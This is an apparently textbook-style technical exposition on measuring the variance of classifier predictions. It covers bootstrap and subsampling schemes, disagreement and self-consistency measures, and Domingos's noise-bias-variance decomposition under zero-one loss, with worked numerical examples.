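Much of the evidence on neural networks comes from researchers who wanted better ensembles. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared two ways of making four image classifiers differ before averaging their predictions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ensemble's accuracy was 80.7% when all four networks trained on the full dataset from different starting weights, and 78.4% when each trained on its own bootstrap replicate. They also trained networks on 31,500 images with no duplicates, about 63% of the training set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so most of the drop came from having fewer distinct images. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using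 Deep Ensembles* (2016) likewise trained every network on the whole dataset, and that became the usual practice.

Missing rows may be only part of the explanation. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct rows and still found bootstrapping no better than simpler methods.

These results show that a network trained on a bootstrap replicate is a worse model than the one the analyst intends to use, and its predictions may vary differently. They don't settle whether the bootstrap estimate of variance is right, because a method that builds poor ensembles can still measure variance well.

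In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) trained 25 networks with different seeds on each of 25 resampled versions of CIFAR-10 and split the uncertainty in the predicted probabilities into a data component and a seed component. They mostly used a smooth version of the bootstrap, which gives every row a random positive weight so that no row drops out. With these weights, the data component was on average 11% as large as the seed component, compared with 24% for the ordinary bootstrap.

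The two versions should agree for a smooth learner with plenty of data, but for these networks the choice of weights roughly doubled the estimated effect of the data. Without fresh samples, we can't tell which estimate is more accurate. Keeping every row isn't always safer, because a nearest-neighbour predictor that uses only the closest row would find the same one every time, and the smooth bootstrap would show no disagreement.

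The relative size of the data and seed components also depends on the task. In Jain and Bates's experiments, the data component was 30% as large as the seed component on ImageNet, which has over a million images, and 66% as large on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) simulated new target values for the training rows and compared two sets of 50 networks, one with new targets for each network and one with the same targets throughout. With fewer than 5,000 rows, the targets contributed more variance than the randomness in training did. Changing only the seed is therefore a poor substitute for resampling when the dataset is small.

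### Other ways to draw the training sets

If overlap between replicates causes the misstatement, the analyst can reduce the overlap. The most direct way is to split the training rows at random into two halves, train a model on each, and count how often the two models disagree. If the rows are independent, so are the halves. Repeating this with new random splits and averaging the results gives a more stable estimate, provided the analyst compares only the two models from the same split, since halves from different splits overlap.

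Subsampling draws m rows without replacement, with m smaller than n. The m-out-of-n bootstrap also draws fewer than n rows, but with replacement. The table applies each method to the nearest-neighbour example. The chance that two models use the same neighbour is still (1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the probability that a training set leaves out a given row, except for the separate samples and the disjoint halves, where the chance is zero.

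| Training sets | Chance that both models use the same neighbour | Expected disagreement | Share of the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 0 | 0.180 | 100% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.462 | 0.097 | 54% |
| Random halves from different splits | 0.333 | 0.120 | 67% |
| Subsamples of 10% | 0.053 | 0.171 | 95% |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap with m = 0.1n | 0.050 | 0.171 | 95% |
| Two halves of the same split | 0 | 0.180 | 100% |

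The example makes smaller training sets look better for estimating the variance than they usually are, because with a constant local probability the true disagreement is the same for any large sample. For most models, training on disjoint halves overstates the variance of a model trained on all n examples. Setting m to n/10 removes most of the overlap between training sets, but it measures the variance of a model trained on a tenth of the data.

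The variance of scores across subsamples can sometimes be corrected for the smaller sample size. The mean of m rows drawn without replacement from n has variance (s²/m)(1 − m/n), where s² is the variance of the rows. Multiplying this by m/(n − m) gives s²/n, the variance of a mean of n rows. The same factor works for scores that behave like averages, but there is no general correction for disagreement between labels. Clarté and colleagues found subsampling more accurate than the bootstrap when features outnumbered rows and the penalty was weak, but less accurate for linear regression when rows were plentiful.

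El Karoui and Purdom tried to correct the bootstrap by adjusting the weights it gives to rows. With the right adjustment, the estimated variance matched the true one. But the right adjustment depends on how the features are distributed. With half as many features as rows, setting their tuning value to 0.95 instead of 0.92 made the estimated variance about 30% too large.

An analyst with a very large dataset can avoid these approximations by drawing separate training sets from it, as the GUSTO-I study did with training sets of 500 patients. Two such sets, drawn from 40,830 patients, share about 1% of their rows.

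A large dataset also lets the analyst test the bootstrap. With 40,000 rows, the analyst can form 20 separate sets of 2,000, train a model on each and measure how often the models disagree. Bootstrapping several of the sets individually should give about the same figure on average. If it gives 0.06 and the separate sets give 0.10, the bootstrap underestimates disagreement by two-fifths at 2,000 rows. The shortfall at 40,000 rows may differ, but guessing that it is the same is better than assuming there is none.

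Resampling rows individually can understate the variance when the rows are dependent. Suppose 100 patients contribute 10 rows each, and measurements from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the 1,000 rows then has 5.5 times the variance estimated by resampling individual rows. Resampling rows also almost never leaves a patient out completely, whereas a new sample would consist of different patients. The analyst should instead draw 100 patients with replacement and include all the rows of each one. This assumes that the patients are independent and numerous enough to represent the population. The test set should also consist of separate patients, so that the models are not tested on people whose other rows they trained on.

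For data in time order, the moving blocks bootstrap, described in Efron and Tibshirani's book, draws runs of consecutive rows. The blocks must be long enough that rows further apart are nearly independent, but short enough to leave many blocks to draw from. The method also assumes that the process generating the data stays the same over the whole period. If a hospital changed its admission policy halfway through, resampling mixes blocks from before and after the change in an order that could not have occurred.

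### What resampled rows leave out

None of these methods corrects a dataset that misrepresents the population. If 45% of 10,000 sampled people have label 1 because the collectors searched where such people were common, the bootstrap gives a standard error of half a percentage point around 45%, even if the population figure is 30%.

The bootstrap also misses changes in the population after the data are collected. Resampling one hospital's records shows how the model might have differed had other patients arrived at that hospital during the same period, but not how it would differ if trained at another hospital or on next year's patients. With records from many hospitals, the analyst can resample whole hospitals to capture some of the variation between them, but next year's records don't yet exist to be resampled.

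Row resampling also never changes a person's label. Someone who repaid a loan might have defaulted with the same income and credit history, but every replicate that includes them records a repayment. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study this source of arbitrariness in *Observational Multiplicity*. They point out that collecting new labels for the same people is often impossible, since a lender can't rerun a loan that has already ended.

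How much this matters depends on how many similar people the dataset contains. In an example from the paper, a logistic regression estimates a separate probability for each group of people with identical features. For a group of size g whose true probability is p, redrawing the labels gives the estimate a variance of about p(1 − p)/g. With p = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point for a group of 2,000 and 10 points for a group of 20. Row resampling can capture much of this variation because people in the same group have different labels, but for someone with no close match in the dataset, there is only one recorded label to resample.

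To estimate the effect, George and colleagues keep everyone's features and redraw the labels. They fit a model to the original data, use its predicted probability for each person to draw a new label, and train a new model on the result. They repeat this many times and use the variance of each person's predicted probability across the new models to estimate what they call regret. Regret was below 0.0001 for 98% of nearly 10 million home loans, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points.

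The method assumes that the first model's probabilities are roughly right. George and colleagues tested it on three datasets whose labels they generated from known probabilities, using 300 redraws each time. The estimates generally followed the true values but varied considerably from one set of original labels to another. In a bank-marketing dataset, they were usually too low for the people with the highest true regret. The method is useless if the model reproduces its training labels exactly. For example, a nearest-neighbour predictor with k = 1 gives everyone in its training data a probability of 0 or 1, so every redraw returns the original labels and the estimated regret is zero.

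## Four ways to turn votes into a variance

After the models vote on every test case, the analyst has to choose how to summarise the votes. Suppose 90 of 100 models put a case in class 0 and the other 10 put it in class 1. The share of models that disagree with the majority is 0.10. The chance that two different models give the case different labels is 0.18. If the labels are coded 0 and 1, their ordinary variance is 0.09. Researchers have used all three numbers as the variance of a classifier's predictions. A fourth option is to count the cases on which agreement falls below some threshold.

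### How often a model departs from the majority

To get a definition of variance that works for any loss function, Domingos starts from the main prediction, the single prediction with the smallest average loss against all the models' predictions. Under squared loss this is the mean of the predictions, under absolute loss the median, and under zero-one loss the most frequent label. For example, if 60% of the models predict class 1, predicting 1 has an average zero-one loss of 0.4 and predicting 0 has an average loss of 0.6, so the main prediction is 1.

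Main-prediction variance is the average loss of the models' predictions measured against the main prediction. For two classes under zero-one loss it equals the minority's share of the votes:

m = min(p, 1 − p)

One way to define the variance is as the probability that a randomly chosen model predicts a different class from the majority. It is 0 if the models are unanimous and 0.5 if they split evenly between two classes.

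James arrived at the same definition from a list of requirements. The definition must give the usual variance under squared loss, must not depend on the true labels, and must be zero only if every training set leads to the same prediction. James acknowledges that other definitions can also meet these requirements.

The minority's share also appears under other names. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of how much the members of an ensemble differ. Their "entropy measure", whose formula contains no logarithm, is the minority's share rescaled so that the most even split scores 1. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) uses the name "obscurity" and describes it as a count of the models that disagree with the majority.

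### How often two models differ

Cooper and colleagues compare the models with each other instead of with a central prediction. They define variance as the average loss between the predictions of two models drawn independently from the distribution over models. Under zero-one loss, this is the probability that the two models give the case different labels. The first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0 with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

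pairwise disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

self-consistency = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

To estimate self-consistency, the analyst counts pairs of models as before. If B₁ of the B models vote for class 1 and B₀ for class 0, then 2B₀B₁ of the B(B − 1) ordered pairs disagree and the rest agree, so the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Counting the agreeing pairs directly gives the same answer. Each of the B₁ models that voted for class 1 agrees with the B₁ − 1 others that did, and likewise for class 0, so B₁(B₁ − 1) + B₀(B₀ − 1) pairs agree. This count also works for more than two classes, with one term per class.

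Cooper and colleagues define variance as the average loss between two models, which is (C01 + C10)p(1 − p) if a false positive costs C01 and a false negative costs C10. Costs of 1 and 3 give the same decision threshold as costs of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1/4, and therefore the same predictions, but the variance is twice as large with the first pair. For this reason Cooper and colleagues report self-consistency, which leaves the costs out of the formula, although they still affect the result through the threshold.

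*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) counts disagreeing pairs in the same way, but within a Rashomon set, a set of models that perform almost equally well on the task. A particular training procedure might rarely or never produce some of those models, so a pairwise disagreement of 0.2 in a Rashomon set doesn't mean that retraining would change a fifth of the labels.

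### Kohavi and Wolpert's variance

Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, proposed a variance that, unlike Dietterich and Kong's, can't be negative. If pᵢ is the share of models that predict class i, their variance is

½(1 − Σpᵢ²)

For two classes this simplifies to p(1 − p), the ordinary variance of a label coded 0 or 1.

The sum Σpᵢ² is the probability that two independently drawn models choose the same class, so Kohavi and Wolpert's variance is always half the pairwise disagreement. The factor of one half is justified because halving the average squared loss between two independent predictions gives the usual variance. Half the average loss between two models therefore satisfies all of James's requirements for a variance. Main-prediction variance does too, so the requirements alone don't determine which definition to use.

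An evenly split case can score 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on the paper. The score of 1 comes from Kulynych and colleagues, who double the pairwise disagreement. The three scales always rank models and groups in the same order.

The estimates can differ slightly as well. Kuncheva and Whitaker calculate Kohavi and Wolpert's variance by putting the observed vote shares into the formula. With L models, this gives (L − 1)/(2L) times the average pairwise disagreement, rather than half of it, because the calculation also pairs each model with itself. Kohavi and Wolpert had warned that estimates based on raw vote frequencies are biased and shown how to correct them.

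### The share of cases below a threshold

An analyst can also choose a minimum level of self-consistency and report the share of test cases below it. Cooper and colleagues use 0.75 in their examples and note that the right level depends on the task. With random forests on COMPAS, almost half of the test set fell below 0.75.

A self-consistency of 0.75 requires about 85% of the models to agree on a label. If only three-quarters agree, two models picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so self-consistency is 0.625. With 101 models, a split of 87 to 14 meets the 0.75 threshold with a self-consistency of 0.759, while a split of 86 to 15 falls short with 0.745.

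The most extreme version of this summary is ambiguity, the share of cases on which the models are not unanimous. It depends heavily on how many models the analyst trains. If 1% of all possible models predict differently from the rest on a case, a sample of ten models has a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 101 has a 64% chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of such measures, lists ambiguity as monotonic, meaning that adding models can't lower it, and self-consistency as not monotonic. Ambiguity figures from studies with different numbers of models are therefore not directly comparable.

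### One case with two classes

For a single case with two classes, the choice between the first three definitions changes the number but not the ranking. One of p and 1 − p is always the minority's share m, so p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) and

pairwise disagreement = 2m(1 − m)

This increases steadily as m goes from 0 to 0.5, so a case with a larger minority also has higher pairwise disagreement and higher Kohavi-Wolpert variance.

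| Minority share (main-prediction variance) | Pairwise disagreement | Kohavi-Wolpert variance | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.0475 | 0.905 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Non-Stationary Learning*, Stapenhurst and Brown express the same relationship through the voting margin, whose size is the majority's share of the votes minus the minority's. Kohavi and Wolpert's variance is (1 − margin²)/4, so a 90–10 split has a margin of 0.8 and a variance of 0.09. Under all three definitions, variance increases as the margin narrows.

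The threshold is coarser because it treats an 80–20 split and a 50–50 split alike. Both have a self-consistency below 0.75. But it never reverses the order of two cases.

### How averages reverse the order

Variance definitions that agree on every case can still disagree on averages. Suppose every case in group A has p = 0.1. In group B, 24% of the cases have p = 0.5 and the models are unanimous on the rest.

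| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group with more variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average main-prediction variance | 0.10 | 0.12 | B |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 0.18 | 0.12 | A |
| Average Kohavi-Wolpert variance | 0.09 | 0.06 | A |
| Share below 0.75 self-consistency | 0% | 24% | B |

If each group has 100 people, a randomly chosen model disagrees with the majority vote on an average of 10 people in group A and 12 in group B. If a second model replaces it, an average of 18 people in group A and 12 in group B get a new label. The two measures rank the groups differently, so which group's predictions vary more depends on which kind of variation matters to the analyst.

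The reversal comes from the shapes of the curves. Main-prediction variance rises linearly with the size of the minority, so an increase from 0% to 10% adds 0.10, as does an increase from 40% to 50%. Pairwise disagreement rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the same two steps add 0.18 and 0.02.

The rate of disagreement between pairs of models flattens as dissenters become more common, because two dissenters agree with each other. When dissenters are rare, a pair almost never includes two of them, so nearly every dissenter in a pair produces a disagreement. In an even split, half of all pairs agree, and half of those agree on whichever label is treated as the minority. The same amount of dissent therefore produces more disagreement when it is spread thinly over many cases, as in group A, than when it is concentrated in a few, as in group B.

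An exact formula follows from averaging 2m(1 − m) over a group. Let M be the group's average main-prediction variance and V the variance of m between its cases. Then

average pairwise disagreement = 2M(1 − M) − 2V

In group A, every case has the same m, so V is zero and the average is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In group B, M is 0.12 and V is 0.0456, so the average is 0.2112 − 0.0912 = 0.12.

The average pairwise disagreement is highest, at 2M(1 − M), if all cases have the same m. It is lowest, at M, if every case is either unanimous or evenly split. Groups A and B are at these two extremes. A reader can use these limits to tell when a reversal is impossible. Group A has M = 0.10, so its average pairwise disagreement can't exceed 0.18. Any group with an M of 0.18 or more must have an average pairwise disagreement of at least 0.18, so it can't rank below group A by either measure. In general, a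 reversal can't occur when one group's average main-prediction variance is at least twice the other's, so reversals are a concern only when the two averages are fairly close.

The share of cases below a threshold can also change the order of the groups, depending on where the threshold lies. Every case in group A has a self-consistency of 0.82. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 increases group A's share from 0% to 100%, while group B's stays at 24%.

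Estimation error affects this share too. With 25 models, a case falls below 0.75 if at least four models differ from the majority. For a case with p = 0.1, this happens by chance about 24% of the time. The expected share of group A below the threshold is therefore about 24%, the same as for group B, even though none of group A's cases belongs there. With 101 models, the expected share for group A is still about 8%. Reporting this share therefore requires more models than reporting an average, especially if many cases lie near the threshold.

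### How accuracy limits disagreement

The same curve shows how much two-class models with a given error rate can disagree. Let w be the share of models that mislabel a case. Pairwise disagreement on that case is 2w(1 − w), because with two classes, two models differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the models' average error rate is e, w averages e over the test set. Average pairwise disagreement is highest when w equals e for every case, so it can't exceed 2e(1 − e), apart from a small correction for a finite number of models. Models that are wrong 20% of the time can disagree on at most 32% of cases on average. Their average main-prediction variance can't exceed 20%, because the minority's share is never larger than w.

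Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derived a lower bound on the average self-consistency of any finite set of two-class models. They then trained similarly accurate models to predict reoffending, using records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia. The models agreed much more often than this minimum. Agreement falls to the minimum only when the same share of models mislabels each person. Models that mostly mislabel the same people disagree far less.

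An average pairwise disagreement of 0.10 is close to the maximum for models with a 6% error rate (0.11) but far below the maximum for models with a 30% error rate (0.42). At the 6% error rate, the models make mistakes on different people each time, while at 30% most of the mistakes recur on the same people.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the definitions can disagree even about which of two individual cases has the higher variance. Suppose the models' votes split 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 over five classes on the first case, and evenly between two classes on the second. Main-prediction variance is one minus the largest share, which is 0.4 for the first case and 0.5 for the second. Pairwise disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 − (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.60 for the first case and 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50 for the second.

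The first case has fewer dissenters, but they disagree with each other as well as with the majority. In general,

pairwise disagreement = 2m(1 − m) + m²d

where d is the probability that two models which both depart from the main prediction choose different classes. With two classes, d is always zero. In the first case it is 0.75, so the second term adds 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12 to the 0.48 that two classes would give.

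Reversals like this may be uncommon in practice. James calculated both main-prediction variance and Kohavi and Wolpert's variance for seven classifiers on a simulated problem with 26 classes and eight classifiers on another with 10. Both measures ranked the classifiers in the same order on each problem, although some had similar variances. On the 26-class problem, a decision tree's variance was 5% higher than a nearest-neighbour classifier's by Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, but only 1% higher by main-prediction variance.

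Some researchers, including Kuncheva and Whitaker, avoid the complications of several classes by recording only whether each model is right or wrong. With two classes this only renames the votes, but with more, two models that make different mistakes count as agreeing. If the correct label in the five-class example is the one with 60% of the votes, pairwise disagreement falls from 0.60 to 0.48. This is below the 0.50 of the evenly split case, so the order reverses again.

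Self-consistency can also fall below 0.5 when there are more than two classes. It is 0.40 in the five-class example, and its minimum is 1/K for K classes. A threshold of 0.75 still requires nearly the same majority as with two classes, about 85% of the votes if the remaining votes all go to one class and about 87% if they all go to different classes.

### Which summary for which purpose

An organisation that plans to replace one deployed model with another should use pairwise disagreement. If the two models are trained on independent samples, an average disagreement of 0.12 over 10,000 loan applicants means that the replacement would change about 1,200 decisions. Fewer will usually change if the new training set keeps most of the old rows. This figure averages over all the models the organisation might have deployed. Once a particular model is in use, the analyst can count how often retrained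 models disagree with it, as Riley and Collins do with their classification instability index.

A percentage of pairs can look alarming to a reader who mistakes it for a percentage of models. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* retrains a classifier ten times on BACE, a dataset of molecules that may block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, and shows six molecules whose predicted class differs in at least 36% of the 45 pairs of models. A molecule reaches 36% when just two of the ten models differ from the other eight, because that produces 16 differing pairs.

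Main-prediction variance is the right choice when the goal is to compare a single model with the majority vote. A hospital might develop an ensemble of 101 models but deploy only one because a single model is easier to explain. The average main-prediction variance estimates the share of patients whom the deployed model would label differently from the ensemble. Main-prediction variance is also the variance term in Domingos's breakdown of error into noise, bias and variance. Its weakness is that the majority label can change from one ensemble to the next when the vote is close.

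Kohavi and Wolpert's version always gives the same ranking as pairwise disagreement, so it has no separate practical use, but it is convenient in calculations. Because p(1 − p) is an ordinary variance, the law of total variance splits it into parts due to the data and the seeds, as it does for scores.

None of the averages can show whether anyone's result is close to a coin flip. An average pairwise disagreement of 0.12 could mean that 24% of people have evenly split votes, as in group B, or that about 6% of the models are in the minority for every person. To find the people affected, the analyst needs each person's vote share and can then count how many pass a threshold. The threshold should reflect how much disagreement is tolerable for the decision. It is clearer and easier to justify as a share of models ("at least 30% of the models disagreed") than as a self-consistency ("self-consistency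 was at most 0.58").

Whatever the purpose, the analyst should publish the distribution of p as well as the chosen summary. Kulynych and colleagues found that disagreement varied considerably across examples, which an average can't show. Cooper and colleagues plot the share of test cases below every level of self-consistency, so readers can apply their own threshold.

A histogram of p contains slightly more information than one of self-consistency, because self-consistency is the same for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Readers can calculate all four summaries from it when there are two classes, but with more classes they need the number of votes for each class on each case. The analyst should also state how many models voted, since the histogram is wider when there are few. With 25 models, the estimated vote shares for group A's identical cases would mostly fall between 0 and 0.2.

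## Splitting error into noise, bias and variance

Main-prediction variance has a use that pairwise disagreement lacks, because it fits into a formula for a classifier's expected error. Domingos proposed the formula in 2000:

expected loss = c₁ × N + B + c₂ × V

- The noise N is the average loss of the optimal prediction, measured against the label.
- The bias B is the loss of the main prediction, measured against the optimal prediction.
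- The variance V is the main-prediction variance.

The optimal prediction is the one the Bayes-optimal classifier makes. The multipliers c₁ and c₂ depend on the loss function. Under squared loss both equal 1, and the formula is the identity derived earlier for scores. Under zero-one loss, the bias of a single case is 0 if the main prediction matches the optimal one and 1 if it doesn't. Domingos calls these cases unbiased and biased, respectively. With two classes, c₂ is 1 on an unbiased case and −1 on a biased one.

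### The proof for two classes

For one test case, let a be the share of all possible models that predict its optimal class. The noise N is the probability that the label differs from the optimal class.

A model that predicts the optimal class is wrong with probability N. A model that predicts the other class is wrong whenever the label is the optimal class, which has probability 1 − N. The label of a held-back case is independent of the training data, so averaging over the models gives

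expected loss = aN + (1 − a)(1 − N) = (2a − 1)N + (1 − a)

The noise multiplier c₁ is therefore 2a − 1. The remaining term, 1 − a, is the share of models that do not predict the optimal class, and it must equal B + c₂V.

Suppose more than half of the models predict the optimal class. The main prediction is then the optimal class, so B = 0. The models that differ from the main prediction are those that don't predict the optimal class, so V = 1 − a. Therefore 1 − a = B + V, and c₂ = 1.

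Now suppose that fewer than half of the models predict the optimal class. The main prediction is then the other class, so B = 1. With only two classes, every model that disagrees with the main prediction predicts the optimal class, so V = a. Therefore 1 − a = B − V, and c₂ = −1.

The sign changes because a model that disagrees with the majority does worse than the majority on average when the majority predicts the better class, and does better when the majority predicts the worse class.

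### Variance that lowers the error

Suppose a case has noise of 0.1 and 70% of the models predict its optimal class. The main prediction is optimal, so B = 0, V = 0.30 and c₁ = 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The expected loss is

0.4 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.34

Counting the errors directly gives the same result. The 70% of models that predict the optimal class are wrong a tenth of the time, which contributes 0.07, and the other 30% are wrong nine-tenths of the time, which contributes 0.27. The total is 0.34.

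If only 30% of the models predict the optimal class, V is still 0.30, but B is now 1 and c₁ is −0.4. The expected loss is

−0.4 × 0.1 + 1 − 0.30 = 0.66

If every model had made the main prediction, the error would have been 0.10 in the first situation and 0.90 in the second. The same amount of variation therefore raises the error by 0.24 in the first situation and lowers it by 0.24 in the second.

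Noise can also lower the error, because when most models predict the worse class, noise sometimes makes that class correct. Doubling the noise to 0.2 would raise the error from 0.34 to 0.38 in the first situation but lower it from 0.66 to 0.62 in the second.

With more than two classes, dissent helps less on biased cases, because a model can disagree with a wrong majority and still be wrong. Suppose there is no noise and 60% of the models predict the same wrong class. With two classes, the other 40% are right and the error is 0.60. With five classes, if the other 40% are split evenly among the remaining four classes, only 10% of the models are right and the error is 0.90. Domingos proves a version of the formula for more than two classes, in which c₂ on a biased case is minus the fraction of dissenting models that choose the optimal class, here −0.25. He infers that the tolerable amount of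 variance falls as the number of classes grows, other things being equal.

### Net variance

Over a whole test set, variance raises the error on the unbiased cases and lowers it on the biased ones. Domingos calls the balance the net variance. For two classes it is

net variance = average of (1 − 2B)V = Vu − Vb

Here Vu is the sum of the variances of the unbiased cases and Vb is the sum of the variances of the biased cases, each divided by the total number of test cases.

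Suppose a test set has 100 cases and no noise. On 80 of them the majority prediction is right and 10% of the models predict otherwise, so Vu = 0.08. On the other 20 the majority prediction is wrong and 30% of the models predict otherwise, so Vb = 0.06. The net variance is 0.02, the average bias is 0.20 and the error rate is 0.22. The average main-prediction variance is 0.14, seven times the net variance. Adding 0.14 to the bias instead of the net variance would give an incorrect error rate of 0.34.

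This also means an analyst can't say what percentage of the error is due to variance. In the example, the average variance is 64% of the error and the average bias is 91%. Hägele and colleagues use the share of error that comes from variance as their main measure for language models, but because of this problem they don't compute it under zero-one loss. They report Domingos's bias and variance separately in an appendix and base their main results on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) derives a plain sum of noise, bias and variance for a set of losses that includes this divergence.

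### Trees, boosting and nearest neighbours

Domingos applied the formula to three kinds of classifier, using the 30 datasets and the bootstrap procedure described earlier. Because he assumed zero noise, he counted a case as biased whenever the majority vote differed from its recorded label.

He first varied the size of decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features. The pruning setting of the tree program, C4.5, made surprisingly little difference unless it cut the tree back to a single node, so he limited the number of levels instead. In 25 datasets, bias fell quickly over the first few levels and then usually flattened out. Variance rose with depth in 26 datasets, though slowly in most of them.

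Domingos found that an intermediate depth gave the lowest error in only 10 datasets. A tree with a single level was best in 6, and a tree with no depth limit was best in 14. Textbooks lead one to expect the lowest error at an intermediate depth, where the falling bias and the rising variance balance. Part of the explanation is that the variance on biased cases typically cancelled much of the variance on unbiased ones, so instability raised the deeper trees' error less than their average variance would suggest. He thinks this helps explain why classifiers as unstable as decision trees often work well.

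He then tried boosting, which trains trees in sequence, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and combines them by a weighted vote. Boosting lowered the error in 21 datasets and raised it in 3. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, along with those for a nearest-neighbour classifier when k rose from 1 to 21.

| Change | Bias | Variance on unbiased cases (Vu) | Variance on biased cases (Vb) | Net variance |
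|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting the trees | −0.6 | −3.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Raising k from 1 to 21 | +4.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Boosting helped mostly by lowering net variance. That reduction was statistically significant across the datasets, but the reduction in bias was not. Boosting also reduced variance on biased cases, where variance lowers the error. Domingos suggests that a modified version might lower the error further by increasing variance on biased cases while still reducing it on unbiased ones.

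Raising k changed both kinds of variance in ways that reduced error, but the added bias increased error by much more. Error was lowest at k = 1 in 13 datasets and at k = 21 in 11. This contradicted Friedman's prediction that very large values of k should help.

The nearest-neighbour figures probably understate how much the variance falls. A case's closest training row appears in about 63% of the bootstrap replicates, so with k = 1 the majority vote almost always matches that row's label. If the label is unusual for its neighbourhood, the case counts as biased, even though models trained on fresh samples would mostly predict something else. So some of what Domingos measured as bias at k = 1 was probably variance.

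These are historical results on small datasets. One dataset, on fitting contact lenses, has 24 rows, which leaves 8 for testing. The results show that the textbook trade-off often fails to appear, but the averages in the table are poor predictions for a large modern dataset or a deep network. Valentini and Dietterich (2004), in *Bias-Variance Analysis of Support Vector Machines*, continued this work with a different family of classifiers, again to learn how best to build ensembles from them.

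### Why one label per case hides the noise

Retraining reveals neither the noise nor the bias of a case, because it produces more predictions but no more labels.

If several people label the same case independently, the minority's share of their labels estimates the noise. With a single label, the estimate is always zero. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the estimate is never too high on average and that the shortfall shrinks as the number of labels grows. If the true noise is 0.30, three labels give 0.21 on average and five give 0.25. Main-prediction variance has the same downward bias when it is computed from few models.

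Some image datasets do have many labels per case. CIFAR-10H has 47 to 63 for each of 10,000 small photographs. Ushio and colleagues show that the noise estimated from these labels is higher than a good image classifier's error rate on the original labels, which should be impossible if noise is the lowest achievable error. They attribute this to a difference in how people labelled the images. The original dataset's creators searched for photographs of each class and then shrank them, whereas the CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognise. Repeated labels therefore measure the noise in the process that produced them, which may not be the process that produced the test labels.

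Outcomes such as reoffending or loan repayment happen only once, so the analyst has to use data from similar people, which requires assumptions about how similar people behave.

Estimates of noise can depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) estimated bounds on the noise in the Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For men, a nearest-neighbour method gave a range of 0.10 to 0.19, while a method based on the distance between the two classes gave 0.001 to 0.040. For women, the ranges were 0.04 to 0.07 and 0.001 to 0.027. The two methods' ranges don't overlap for either group, so at least one range for each group must be wrong.

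### Assuming the noise is zero

Many analysts avoid the problem by assuming there is no noise and treating each recorded label as the optimal prediction. The program that Domingos published with his paper, *Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss* (2000), makes this assumption. It gives a case a bias of 1 if the majority vote differs from the recorded label and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the average bias from the average loss to get the net variance.

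This procedure counts any noise as bias. Suppose every case in a test set has noise of 0.2, the main prediction is always optimal, and 20% of the models differ from it on each case. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The main prediction differs from a fifth of the recorded labels, so the procedure would give a bias of 0.20 and a net variance of 0.12, although the true bias is zero. No classifier can remove the 0.20, but an analyst who compared the two numbers would conclude that the classifier was too rigid and try a more flexible one. That classifier would probably vary more, whereas a less flexible one might have reduced the 0.12.

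The 0.12 is still useful. It is the error rate of a randomly chosen model minus that of the majority vote, both measured against the recorded labels, so we can compute it without knowing the noise. It equals what James calls the variance effect. With the true noise in the formula, the net variance would be 0.20 and the noise term would shrink to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which gives the same total of 0.32.

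James found an example in a dataset on skin diseases where assuming zero noise could lead to the wrong choice of tree size. A decision tree with ten leaves had an error rate of 7.1%. He estimated that noise contributed 2.0 percentage points, bias 2.3 and variance 2.9. Because variance contributed more than bias, he suggested that a smaller tree might do better. If he had assumed zero noise, the estimated contribution of bias would have risen to 4.3 points, and the same reasoning would have favoured a larger tree.

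His own results show that the comparison is only a rough guide even when the noise estimate is right. He also trained a tree with five end points on this dataset, and its error rate was 10.3%. A tree with six to nine end points might still have beaten both. But the larger contribution isn't necessarily the easier one to reduce, because that depends on how fast each contribution changes as the tree grows or shrinks. The analyst should train trees of several sizes and compare their errors on held-back data, which requires no noise estimate.

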